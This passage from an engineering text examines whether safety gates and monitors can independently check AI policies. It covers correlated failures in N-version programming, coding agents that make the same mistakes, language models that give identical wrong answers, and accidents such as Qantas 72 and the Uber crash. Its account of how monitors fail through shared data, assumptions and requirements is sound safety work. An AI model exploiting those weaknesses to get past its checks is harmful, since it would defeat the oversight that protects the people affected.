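Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three former students spent several years criticising the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Avizienis complained of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and conjectured that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. The critics also thought the task was too small and 200 acceptance tests were too few. They cited their own experiment as counter-evidence, in which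 six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson answered that this count did not address the question, because faults in quite different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not published a test of whether failures coincided. Knight and Leveson also argued that the UCLA programs had little opportunity to differ, because the 64-page specification prescribed algorithms as well as requirements. Their own specification, which Avizienis had criticised for being only six pages long, left the method to the programmer. They also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, whose developers used a method close to UCLA's. One of the critics helped to analyse the results, and the analysis again rejected the hypothesis that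 the programs failed independently.

The reply is convincing on all of these points, but another criticism deserved more weight. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that programs which fail on the same input produce a wrong result only if their errors are similar. If the errors differ, the voter can detect the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has also failed, since otherwise anyone could make a program perfectly reliable by having it abort every time. That is true of an aircraft's flight controls, which have to keep working, but a payment system can hold an invoice when two programs disagree about the amount, and the company loses only some of a clerk's time. Joseph's argument doesn't help when the programs answer a yes-or-no question, because two wrong answers to such a question are always the same.

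Later experiments suggest that Avizienis was partly right about method. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a University of Iowa and Rockwell project that used more careful specifications and much heavier testing. Even before the second round of acceptance tests, a vote among three of its programs failed about 13 times less often than a single program. For the NASA programs, Bishop gives an average improvement of only a factor of 4, although the failure rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a factor of about 30. The improvement also varied widely. At least 60% of the groups of three NASA programs masked every failure, while about 10% reduced the failure rate by a fifth or less because their programs had similar faults.

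### How unrelated faults produce joint failures

Bishop reports an experiment in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote protection software for a nuclear reactor. Some pairs of faults caused joint failures far more often than independence predicted, even though the faults were unrelated. This happened because other parts of the calculation hid most of the errors.

Suppose two separately written programs should each shut down a reactor if any one of several readings is too high. If a program gets one reading wrong, the mistake makes no difference when another reading is too high, because the program shuts the reactor down anyway. The mistake shows only when all the other readings are normal. Those readings are normal for both programs at the same moments, so both programs' mistakes tend to show at the same time.

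Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other readings are all normal on one input in ten, and that each program independently makes an error on 1% of inputs. An error is visible only when the other readings are normal, so each program visibly fails on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of inputs. Both visibly fail on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 of inputs, which is ten times the product of their visible failure rates. Bishop shows that this factor depends on how often the other readings hide an error, not on how often the programs make one, so improving the programs doesn't reduce it.

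The anti-missile task also combines its 15 conditions through many "or" operations, although these hide errors in a somewhat different way. Bishop estimates that this effect could make joint failures ten to a hundred times more common than they would be if the programs failed independently. The task may therefore be close to a worst case. But shared mistakes also limited what voting could achieve in the NASA task, where little could hide errors.

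The reactor experiment also produced the opposite result in one pair of similar functions. A fault in the first program always turned a 0 into a 1, while a fault in the second always turned a 1 into a 0, so the two faults could never make both programs wrong on the same input. Designers can aim for something similar by making a gate refuse a proposal whenever data are missing or a calculation fails. Most of the gate's mistakes will then be false alarms, which cannot let a policy's dangerous proposal through.

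### Writing checks for someone else's program

The closest test of separately written checks is *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall, 1990). In the study, 24 programmers first wrote checks for an aerospace program from its specification alone. Each programmer then received an existing version of the program and added checks to the code. The researchers ran the resulting programs and compared the errors detected by the checks with those detected by voting among versions.

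Programmers varied greatly in how well they wrote checks. Some checks would have caught an error but were in the wrong place in the program, and many raised alarms about errors that did not exist. Checks based on the specification alone worked less well than those checks combined with others written after reading the code. Familiarity with the program evidently helped people see where it might go wrong, which counts against barring all contact between a gate's developers and the policy's developers.

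Even so, the checks found faults that a comparison of 28 versions over a million inputs had missed. Voting compares only the final results, whereas a check inside the program can examine intermediate values and catch errors that the rest of the calculation would usually hide. A voter could compare intermediate values too, but only if every version calculated the same ones in the same order, which would remove most of the reason for having different versions.

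A gate for a learned policy can seldom check intermediate values in this way, because writing such a check for a neural network requires knowing what the value means. The gate usually has to check the proposed action instead. Its advantage over a second policy has to come from solving an easier problem.

### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

Hiring 27 programmers for one task is expensive, which is one reason N-version programming remained rare. Coding agents have removed most of that cost. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students. It used the original specification, the same requirement to pass 200 acceptance tests, and another million random inputs. Five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, ran 23 language models between them. Each model wrote the program once each in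 Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests.

| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program, in a million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures for a majority vote of three | about 40 | 131 |

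One very poor program makes the agents look more independent than the students. The agents had 3.7 times as many joint failures as expected, compared with ten times for the students, but chance overlaps with this program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, account for about three-quarters of the 115 expected joint failures. The separate figures for each language are clearer. Among the 13 Pascal programs, fewer than three joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently, but there were 419. There were also 419 among the Rust programs and 419 among the Python programs.

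Two of the 15 conditions require a program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5. The circle through all three has a radius of 13, because the points lie almost on a line. If the permitted radius is 6, a program with this fault reports that the points don't fit when they do.

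Changing the language or the agent did not reliably prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Among the 21 programs with any failures, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. In most of these 121 pairs, the two programs came from different agent systems.

Ron and colleagues traced a smaller group of failures in the language models' programs to an ambiguity in the specification, which does not say how to measure certain angles. Two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes them give different answers in borderline cases. Forty years earlier, Knight and Leveson had thought that none of the students' shared faults came from an ambiguity in the specification, which a previous experiment had already helped to debug.

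### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible sets of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68% of the sets never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

Much of the gain comes from outvoting the one very poor program. Without that program, the other 47 average about 173 failures, so the improvement to 131 is modest. Voting helped the students' programs much more, reducing their average failures from 702 to about 40.

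The 5,452 triples that failed at all averaged 416 failures each, almost the same as the 419 inputs on which the programs in each language failed together. This suggests that voting removed the circle mistake completely when one of the three programs had it, but hardly at all when two did. A team using one of these triples would have had no warning from the voter, because the majority would have agreed on the wrong answer.

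The experiment was limited to one task, on which errors are unusually hard to detect. Each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program, so another run would give different counts. The specification has been public for decades, and the models' training data may have included solutions.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. The researchers used three kinds of prompt, one of which asked for unconventional solutions. They discarded any program that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about ten ordinary tests and twenty edge cases per problem.

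For each pair of programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail three of ten tests, for example, chance gives an average of 0.9 shared failures. On ordinary tests, shared failures exceeded chance by an average of 2.04 standard deviations, which in this example would mean about 2.3 shared failures out of a possible three. On edge cases, the average excess was 3.39 standard deviations. That is discouraging because a second opinion would be most useful on unusual inputs.

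This measure treats every test as equally hard, so some of the excess reflects hard tests. Those shared failures still matter to a designer, even when the difficulty of the test explains them.

Programs written by different models were less alike in their failures than programs written by the same model, and the least correlated pair of models scored 0.80. Changing the programming language had a smaller effect, and asking for an unconventional solution had almost none. Asking the same model to "try a different approach" is therefore more likely to change how the code looks than how it fails.

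Nogueira and colleagues also measured how often a program or a vote passed every test for a problem. Single programs did so 88% of the time, votes of three programs 90% and votes of five 91%. The votes achieved only 43% and 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. The researchers also inspected the code by hand and found that even programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault. Most of the models were small or already dated, so the success rates are a poor guide to current coding agents. The correlated failures may persist, since Ron and colleagues found the same problem with newer models.

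### Different models, the same wrong answer

The invoice agent reads documents and makes judgements, so it matters whether language models also make the same mistakes outside programming. A company might use a second model, from a different developer, to review each payment. If the two models tend to misread the same invoices in the same way, their agreement is weak evidence that the payment is right.

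Multiple-choice questions can be used to measure whether models fail separately. On a question with four options, two models that choose wrong answers at random will pick the same one a third of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

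At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote discards the right answer when only a minority gives it. A gate can instead refuse to act unless every model agrees. All 15 models could have agreed on a wrong answer for at most 1.6% of these questions. But the gate would raise a false alarm whenever the majority was right and even one model was wrong, which with 15 models might happen in most difficult cases.

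*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined far more models, 349 in one collection of test results and 71 in another, and found substantial agreement between models when both were wrong. Some of this agreement has an obvious cause, as with two of Meta's Llama models, one built on the other, which gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions. They gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of those, so a buyer who chose them for their different suppliers would have gained almost nothing.

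Confidence does not reliably expose shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT and Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of them wrong, and when a GPT model and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to keep giving it when asked repeatedly. The main comparison had only 12 questions that both models got wrong, too few to establish that they chose the same wrong option more often than they would by chance.

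It is unclear whether better models will make this problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models agreed more often when wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had failure patterns less like those of other models. Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Strong models might seldom fail on the same case, yet give the same answer when they do. A company using two strong models as reviewers would then face fewer joint errors, but would be less likely to notice those that remained.

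### When the same model writes the tests

Suppose a company asks a coding model to write its payment gate and then asks the same model to test it. The model interprets "pay each invoice only once" to mean that the gate should never accept an invoice number twice. Its tests submit invoice 1001 twice and check that the gate refuses the second payment. The tests all pass, but the gate later refuses to pay the first invoice from a second supplier that also starts its numbering at 1001.

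Zietsman (2026) argues that AI review of AI-written code is circular unless there is an executable specification, a statement of the requirements that a computer can run as a test. Without one, the reviewer and the author both work from the code, and they were trained on similar data. The review can show that the code is consistent with itself, but not that it does what the company wanted. Zietsman argues this rather than measuring it, and the coding experiments support it only indirectly. They show that models make the same mistakes when they write programs, but not how often a model's tests would repeat the mistake in its own program.

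A similar worry already existed about human testers. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs by Shimeall and Leveson, who found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures. They suggest that people who construct test data are likely to make the same common errors as the programmers. Comparing two versions doesn't solve this. Some advocates of N-version programming had proposed running two programs on huge numbers of inputs and assuming that the output was correct whenever they agreed. In the 1986 experiment, this method would have passed every shared mistake that gave identical wrong results.

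Nogueira and colleagues used a sensible compromise to build their own tests. A language model generated the inputs, including edge cases, but human-written programs produced the expected outputs. They also excluded that model from the group under test. For the payment gate, a model could similarly propose hundreds of strange invoices, and someone in the accounts department could decide which ones the company should pay. That person would need to apply the company's policy before seeing the gate's decisions.

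### A check that does a different job

The shared circle mistake shows how a check can differ from another version of the program. Any three points whose greatest separation is d fit in a circle of radius d/√3, or about 0.58d. A developer could therefore add an invariant that the program must not report that the points don't fit when the permitted radius is at least 0.58d.

In the earlier example, the greatest separation is 10, so a radius of 5.8 is always enough. The permitted radius is 6, so the points fit, but a program with the circle mistake returns that they don't. The check would catch this error without calculating either of the circles that the programs confused. A third program might only have added another vote for the wrong answer.

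The check misses some errors. If the permitted radius were 5.5, the points would still fit and the faulty program would still report that they did not, but the check would not flag the error because 5.5 is below its limit. It also cannot detect a program that reports a fit when there is none, unless the developer adds a second rule that the radius must be at least half of d. The person who writes the check could also misremember the geometry, as the programmers did.

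A simple check therefore has a different weakness from a second version. A second version handles every case but tends to fail on the hard ones, where the first version fails too. A simple check leaves many cases uncovered, but a developer can work out in advance which ones it covers. For example, a second language model might detect that an invoice charges ten times the agreed price, but it might also be misled by the same forged letter as the invoice agent. The payment gate processes neither invoices nor letters, so it would miss the overcharge but could not be misled by the letter.

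The experiments support adding a different kind of check. The 1990 study showed that checks can find what voting misses, but also that many programmers write poor checks. None of the experiments measured how often a small gate and a learned policy fail together, so they can't tell us how independent the two will be. A company that wants to claim a low joint failure rate for its own pair would have to collect cases in which the policy proposed something harmful, including those the gate let through, and count how many the gate stopped.

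## What happens when the gate and the policy share an assumption?

Suppose the vehicle in the braking example is on a wet surface. Its brakes now slow it at 2 m/s² instead of 4, but the AI and the gate both still use the dry figure. The AI heads for the wall at 10 m/s, planning to brake later. The gate calculates that it can wait until the wall is about 14.0 m away. In the worst case, the vehicle accelerates until the next check, so the fallback starts braking at 10.2 m/s with 13.0 m left. On a dry surface it would just stop in time. On the wet one it hits the wall at

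√(10.2² − 2 × 2 × 13.0) = 7.2 m/s.

No component malfunctioned. The gate ran the calculation its designers specified, and the fallback braked as hard as the surface allowed. A second copy of the gate would have intervened at the same moment.

The water made the AI's plan dangerous, so the gate was needed, but the water also made the gate's calculation wrong. If the AI alone had assumed a dry surface, the gate would have taken over at 27.0 m and stopped the vehicle. If the gate alone had assumed one, the AI would have slowed down early, and the gate's mistake might have gone unnoticed for years. Because both made the assumption, this was a common-cause failure, which the term C in Littlewood and Rushby's bound covers.

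The gate could detect its error by comparing the braking it commands with the braking it gets. But if it first brakes 13 m from the wall, the comparison comes too late, because stopping from that speed in the wet takes 26 m. The gate would have to test the brakes briefly while the wall was still well over 27 m away.

The payment gate can fail in the same way if it looks up confirmed accounts in the same supplier database the agent reads. Suppose someone with access to the database replaces a supplier's account number with their own. The agent copies the new number into its proposal. The gate then compares the proposal with the row it came from, so the two match no matter what number the row contains.

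### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the command came from functions meant to keep the aircraft under control at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. An aircraft stalls if this angle becomes too steep. When the flight computers calculate that it is too high, they push the nose down, whatever the pilot does with the stick. The pilot is the primary policy, and these functions are a gate that can replace the pilot's commands.

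Three sensor units sent the computers a value for the angle. The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and they had two defences against a faulty unit:

- If one unit's value stayed too far from the middle value of the three for more than a second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- If unit 1 or unit 2 strayed even briefly, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the current average of units 1 and 2 without first checking it against unit 3.

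These defences could handle a single spike or a lasting error, but not two short spikes if the second was present just as the 1.2 seconds ran out. On this flight, unit 1 was producing many spikes, probably because its processor was labelling the value of one quantity as another. The computers filtered out almost all of them. Two minutes after the spikes began, one coincided with the end of a 1.2-second period. Unit 1 gave 50.6°, unit 2 gave 2.3°, and the computers acted on the average, about 26°.

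The elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, moved 10° in the nose-down direction, and for about 1.8 seconds the captain's stick had no effect. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The ATSB reports that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve of the injured were seriously hurt.

Each flight computer also checked its own work using a command channel and a monitor channel, which had separate processors and power supplies. Different teams had written the channels' software from the same specification. The computer could detect a broken processor or a programming error because the channels would disagree, but it could not detect a mistake in the specification because both channels would follow it and agree.

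The monitor channel eventually tripped, but only because the channels' clocks were not synchronised. The channels sampled the spikes at slightly different moments and briefly calculated different elevator positions. The aircraft had pitched down by the time this disqualified the first computer. The computers that took over used the same algorithm, and less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again.

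The flaw came from an attempt to remove a different common cause. Sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage, so the same disturbance can mislead both, and they can then outvote a correct sensor 1. After this happened on a test flight in December 1991, Airbus redesigned the algorithm and added the 1.2-second memory. The safety assessment of the new version listed a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract. The only cause it identified was two units giving wrong data at once, which it rated at less than once in a billion flight hours, but one faulty unit was enough to cause the accident.

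The ATSB names several checks that could have prevented the accident or reduced its effect, including a limit on how fast each reading may change, a range check, and a comparison with the aircraft's pitch. A range check would have needed tight limits, because the spikes were within the range that the sensor unit allowed. The comparison with pitch looks the most useful. In level flight, pitch and angle of attack are nearly equal, so an aircraft cruising with its nose 2° up can't have an angle of attack of 50°. The pitch reading would have had to come from another unit, since unit 1's pitch data were also wrong.

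Unit 1 had marked its pitch data as invalid while sending out its air data as good. As a first remedy, eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off a unit's air data whenever the other half of the unit reported a fault. When the same failure occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew did so within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. The permanent repair was new software that has no 1.2-second memory and rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its readings oscillate (ATSB, 2011).

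This was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate acceptable under European certification guidance for a failure of this severity.

### The low-fuel warning on G-VATL

On Flight 72, the protection acted on false data. On G-VATL, an Airbus A340, the aircraft's logic discarded an independent warning that was based on correct data.

In February 2005, an Airbus A340-642 was about 11 hours into a flight from Hong Kong to London when one of its four engines ran out of fuel over the Netherlands. A few minutes later, a second began to lose power. The pilots opened valves that let the engines share fuel, which revived the second engine, and landed in Amsterdam on three engines. *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (Barnett, 2007) explains why nobody had known that the remaining fuel was in the wrong tanks.

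An aircraft had two fuel computers, one in charge and one on standby, to move fuel into the tanks that fed its engines. The one in charge also raised the normal warning when a tank fell below 1,000 kg. When its outputs failed, both the fuel transfers and the warnings stopped. A separate set of electronics measured the fuel in the tanks and could send its own low-fuel signal, which was set to trigger at between 704 and 840 kg for the two tanks that ran low. That signal bypassed the fuel computers and went straight to the aircraft's warning computer. But the warning computer used the signal only if it classed both fuel computers as faulty, and it still classed at least one as working, so it did not use the signal.

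Each fuel computer rated its own health from 0 (best) to 7, and the healthier one took control. A computer whose command outputs had failed was at level 4, and one whose internal processors disagreed was at level 5, so the first would stay in control even though it could no longer open a valve. Barnett thinks the standby computer's poorer health may have prevented such a handover. A long enough reset by the crew also cleared the stored faults and returned the level to 0. Crews had reset both computers on the previous flight and again before departure.

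As another safeguard, each fuel computer had an extra processor that recalculated the fuel quantities with different algorithms and could cut off the computer's outputs if the results disagreed. In this aircraft's software version, a programming error prevented it from doing so when it found a discrepancy over low fuel.

Both the independent signal and the warning relied on the fuel computers' assessment of their own health. A rule that the warning should appear if either source triggered it would fix this without a new sensor. The rule produces more false alarms, but in cruise a false alarm only requires the crew to check the fuel display, while a missed warning can lead to the loss of an engine. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* reproduces a recommendation that the US regulator review its large aircraft and ensure that any such warning is independent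 of the fuel control and quantity systems.

A payment gate would have the same weakness if it consulted its own list of accounts only when the supplier database reported an error.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's modifications disabled that braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

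*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives two reasons why the car's two layers of protection were incompatible, which led Uber to remove one of them. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. The two systems also shared a set of brakes, and the brake module had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems tried to brake.

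Uber's system had its own emergency logic, but it used the same predictions of where objects would move as ordinary driving did. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The system then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

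By design, the system then held off braking for one second, in case the danger was a false alarm. By then it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and in that situation it was designed only to slow gradually and sound a warning. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph. The late prediction did more harm than the delay. Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little, because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. At that rate, 1.2 seconds of braking takes only about 8 mph off a car's speed.

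Volvo later simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's path and speed. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians. However, the British safety organisation Thatcham Research recreated the situation on a test track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided it or slowed significantly.

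The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road while streaming a video on a phone as the probable cause, not the disabled brakes. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also found separately that Uber had removed a layer of safety by disabling Volvo's system without replacing all its capabilities.

The operator was supposed to be the fallback, but a person in that position is not independent of the policy either. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when it seldom fails. Improving the policy can therefore make its supervisor less reliable. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash.

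A check that did not use Uber's path predictions could have caught the error, and the car already had one in Volvo's braking system. After the crash, Uber made the two systems compatible by moving its radars to a different frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which braking command would take priority, and it left Volvo's system on.

### What the gate and the policy can share

The incidents and the earlier examples suggest six kinds of shared element.

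| Shared element | Example | A check that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and data | The payment gate and the agent read the same supplier database | A separate list that changes only after a clerk confirms an account |
| Model of the world | The AI and the gate assume dry-surface braking; Uber's emergency logic used the driving system's path predictions | A brake test on the actual surface; Volvo's separate collision detection |
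| Requirements | Both channels of the A330's flight computer followed the 1.2-second rule | A comparison with the aircraft's pitch |
| Software and configuration | The A340 ignored its independent fuel signal unless both fuel computers were faulty | A warning that either signal can trigger |
| Author or training data | Coding agents made the same circle mistake in three programming languages | A limit that a person derives from the geometry |
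| The process that changes both | One monthly release updates the invoice agent, its gate and their tests | Separate approval for changes to the gate |

Unlike a shared valve or sensor, a shared requirement does not appear on a drawing. Shared training data can be even harder to trace. If the company trains its fraud detector on past invoices that the agent labelled as genuine or fraudulent, the detector will learn the agent's blind spots, and nothing in the finished system will show where they came from.

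How changes are made deserves particular attention in a system whose AI is often replaced. A late repair to an algorithm that had already passed its reviews introduced the A330's flaw. European regulators told the ATSB that a certifying authority would not normally look closely at such a change unless it arose from a known or high-profile problem. A payment company faces a similar risk if a new agent triggers too many refusals and the same team, under the same deadline, loosens the gate to stop them.

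### Looking for common causes

Engineers often start with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could produce it. For the payment system, the accident is a payment to a fraudster. Let A be the agent proposing the payment through a mistake of its own, G the gate approving it through a mistake of its own, and D someone altering the database that both of them read. The tree gives

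(A or D) and (G or D) = D or (A and G).

The database term, D, now appears alone on the right-hand side, so that single event is enough to cause the loss. If A and G each have a probability of 0.001, D has a probability of 0.0001, and the three are independent, the chance of a loss is about 0.0001. An analyst who missed the shared dependence on D would multiply 0.0011 by 0.0011 and get an answer about 80 times too low.

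Aviation engineers have a more systematic procedure called common-cause analysis. The industry guideline ARP4761 divides it into three parts. One examines each area of the aircraft for equipment that a nearby failure could damage. Another traces everything that an outside event, such as a fire or a bird strike, could affect. The last, common-mode analysis, checks whether things that the fault tree assumes will fail independently share a design, a requirement, a manufacturer or a maintenance procedure. For the payment gate, an engineer would trace each input back to its origin. The list of confirmed accounts comes from a clerk, who called a number taken from the supplier database.

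These methods find only the failures that somebody thinks to ask about. Airbus's analysts relied partly on the sensor maker's list of ways the unit could fail, which did not include repeated spikes. The ATSB notes that much of the published guidance on fault trees explains how to calculate probabilities, but very little explains how to discover the failures.

Fault injection, in which testers deliberately corrupt an input and watch what the system does, can help fill this gap. Airbus had a simulator that allowed this, but its tests concentrated on the kinds of error its engineers already expected. The ATSB concludes that the engineers could probably have found the flaw by examining how the algorithm responded to every type of input in each of its modes, especially as it switched between them.

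For this algorithm, a systematic search would have been manageable. Suppose a tester places two separate spikes in one unit's readings, each lasting up to a second and starting within two seconds of each other, and moves them in steps of 40 milliseconds, the interval at which the computers monitored the three values. That gives about 23,000 arrangements. In more than a quarter of them, the second spike is present when the 1.2 seconds run out. A tester who tried pairs of spikes at random would have found the problem almost at once, but nobody expected a unit to produce so many spikes. The ATSB accepts that exhaustive testing of a whole flight control system is impractical, but considers a systematic search easier to justify for a part that is small or safety-critical, and a gate is usually both.

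The company can run a similar test on its payment system by changing a supplier's account number in a test copy of the database and asking the agent to pay that supplier's invoice. If the gate approves the payment, its list depends on the database, even if the design documents describe the list as independent.

### Keeping the parts separate

Physical separation protects against fire, flooding and damaged wiring. The A330's flight computers were in different parts of the aircraft, with separate routes for the electrical and hydraulic supplies. This separation did not affect the outcome on Flight 72, because the computers all ran the same algorithm.

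Separating safety staff from developers addresses other causes. At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager. After the crash, Uber set up a separate safety department under an experienced safety manager and made its operational safety and training teams independent of the developers. Staff who aren't responsible for the project's schedule may find it easier to object when someone proposes to disable a braking system.

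Separate teams still share any document they both work from, as happened with the A330's two channels. Isolating the teams completely can also weaken the checks, since programmers in the 1990 self-check experiment wrote better checks after reading the code. A reasonable compromise is to let the gate's developers study the policy but require them to derive the rules from the hazard, and to have someone else approve the result.

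### What three standards require

In the process industries, IEC 61511 (2016 edition) covers the automatic systems that shut down a plant when ordinary control fails. Engineers must keep the ordinary control system separate enough from the safety system to protect the safety system's reliability, unless they build both to the same standard. They must also assess whether protective layers could fail together. If one sensor's failure would both create a dangerous situation and disable the protection against it, the two systems must not share that sensor unless an analysis shows the overall risk is acceptable.

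IEC 61511's treatment of ordinary control systems suits AI controllers well, though it has no special rules for them. It does not allow engineers to assume that an unqualified control system causes dangerous situations less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, however good its record. For AI inside the safety system, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, advises against using AI to correct faults at any of its four safety levels except the lowest.

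The automotive standard ISO 26262 (2018) grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers may divide a grade D requirement between two components, for example by developing the gate to grade D and the policy to ordinary quality standards with no safety grade. To do so, they must show that the two are sufficiently independent, which means looking for failures that spread from one to the other and for causes that could make both fail. The standard's list of possible links includes shared resources, shared information and similar development methods.

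ISO 26262 concerns malfunctions, however, and in Tempe much of the system worked as its designers intended. A companion standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers hazards caused by inadequacies in a system's perception or specification. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements both standards for AI components. It requires developers to set safety requirements for the AI, manage its training and test data throughout its life, and support their claims with an assurance argument.

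Aviation's ARP4754B (2023) distinguishes two kinds of independence between components. Two components have *item development independence* if their developers built them differently enough to make a shared implementation error unlikely. They have *functional independence* if they perform different functions, which makes a shared error in the requirements unlikely. The two channels of the A330's flight computer had a good deal of item development independence but very little functional independence. A gate that tests a few conditions can have both kinds of independence from the policy, provided that its requirements do not simply restate the policy's.

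ARP4754B was not written for machine learning, and the usual methods of software assurance rely on tracing each part of a program to a requirement, which nobody can do for a network's weights. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, the bodies behind ARP4754B, therefore began work on a separate standard, ARP6983. IEC 61511, ISO 26262 and ARP4754B do not specify how different the training data of two learned components must be before engineers can treat them as independent. A company that uses one model to check another has to show that the two are independent itself. Buying them from different suppliers is not sufficient evidence, since models from unrelated companies have given the same wrong answers.

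## Which invariants should be written, and how strict should they be?

A gate can have its own code, sensors and data and still enforce the wrong rule. Suppose the company uses the invoice agent's job description, "pay the amount on the invoice to the account on the invoice", as an invariant. The gate would approve every forged invoice, because the forger supplies both the amount and the account.

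Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor should check properties taken from the assurance case for the whole system, rather than the requirements of the component it monitors. Component requirements mostly list tasks to perform, and carefully developed software usually meets them, so a monitor that checked them would rarely find anything. The remaining mistakes are often in the requirements themselves, and the monitor would repeat them. Some dangers also appear only when several components work together, even if each meets its own requirements.

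Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an A340 whose fuel was in the wrong tanks. Its independent signal responded only to a low level in the tanks that fed the engines, when an emergency was already close. They would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. This check follows from the hazard, which is fuel that cannot reach an engine. It could have triggered an alarm early in the flight, and they think false alarms would have been rare. They accept that such a monitor is redundant if the assurance case is sound. The case must already show that the main system maintains the properties being monitored, so the monitor protects against a mistake in the case.

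### Eight steps from hazard to rule

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the engineering of critical systems in eight simplified steps. For the payment system, they might look like this:

1. Describe the environment, including suppliers, banks, staff and fraudsters.
2. State what the system must do, such as paying correct invoices on time.
3. Analyse the hazards, by asking how these two together could cause harm.
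4. Write safety requirements, with tolerable failure rates.
5. Validate those requirements, by checking that they deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it, and verify that it meets the safety requirements.
8. Put the evidence together in an assurance case.

Engineers repeat the early steps as the design changes, because safeguards introduce new hazards. A fire suppression system can fail or go off by accident, and a payment gate can delay a payment that a small supplier urgently needs.

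Bloomfield and Rushby trace all modern aircraft failures to step 5, sometimes because of mistakes in the first four steps, and say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification (step 7). They call the 737 MAX crashes a typical but egregious example. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the developers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor. A gate that enforced MCAS's requirement to lower the nose when the measured angle was too high would have allowed those commands. Two rules based on the hazard would have blocked them: one sensor must never be enough to push the nose down, and the software must never push harder than the pilots can pull.

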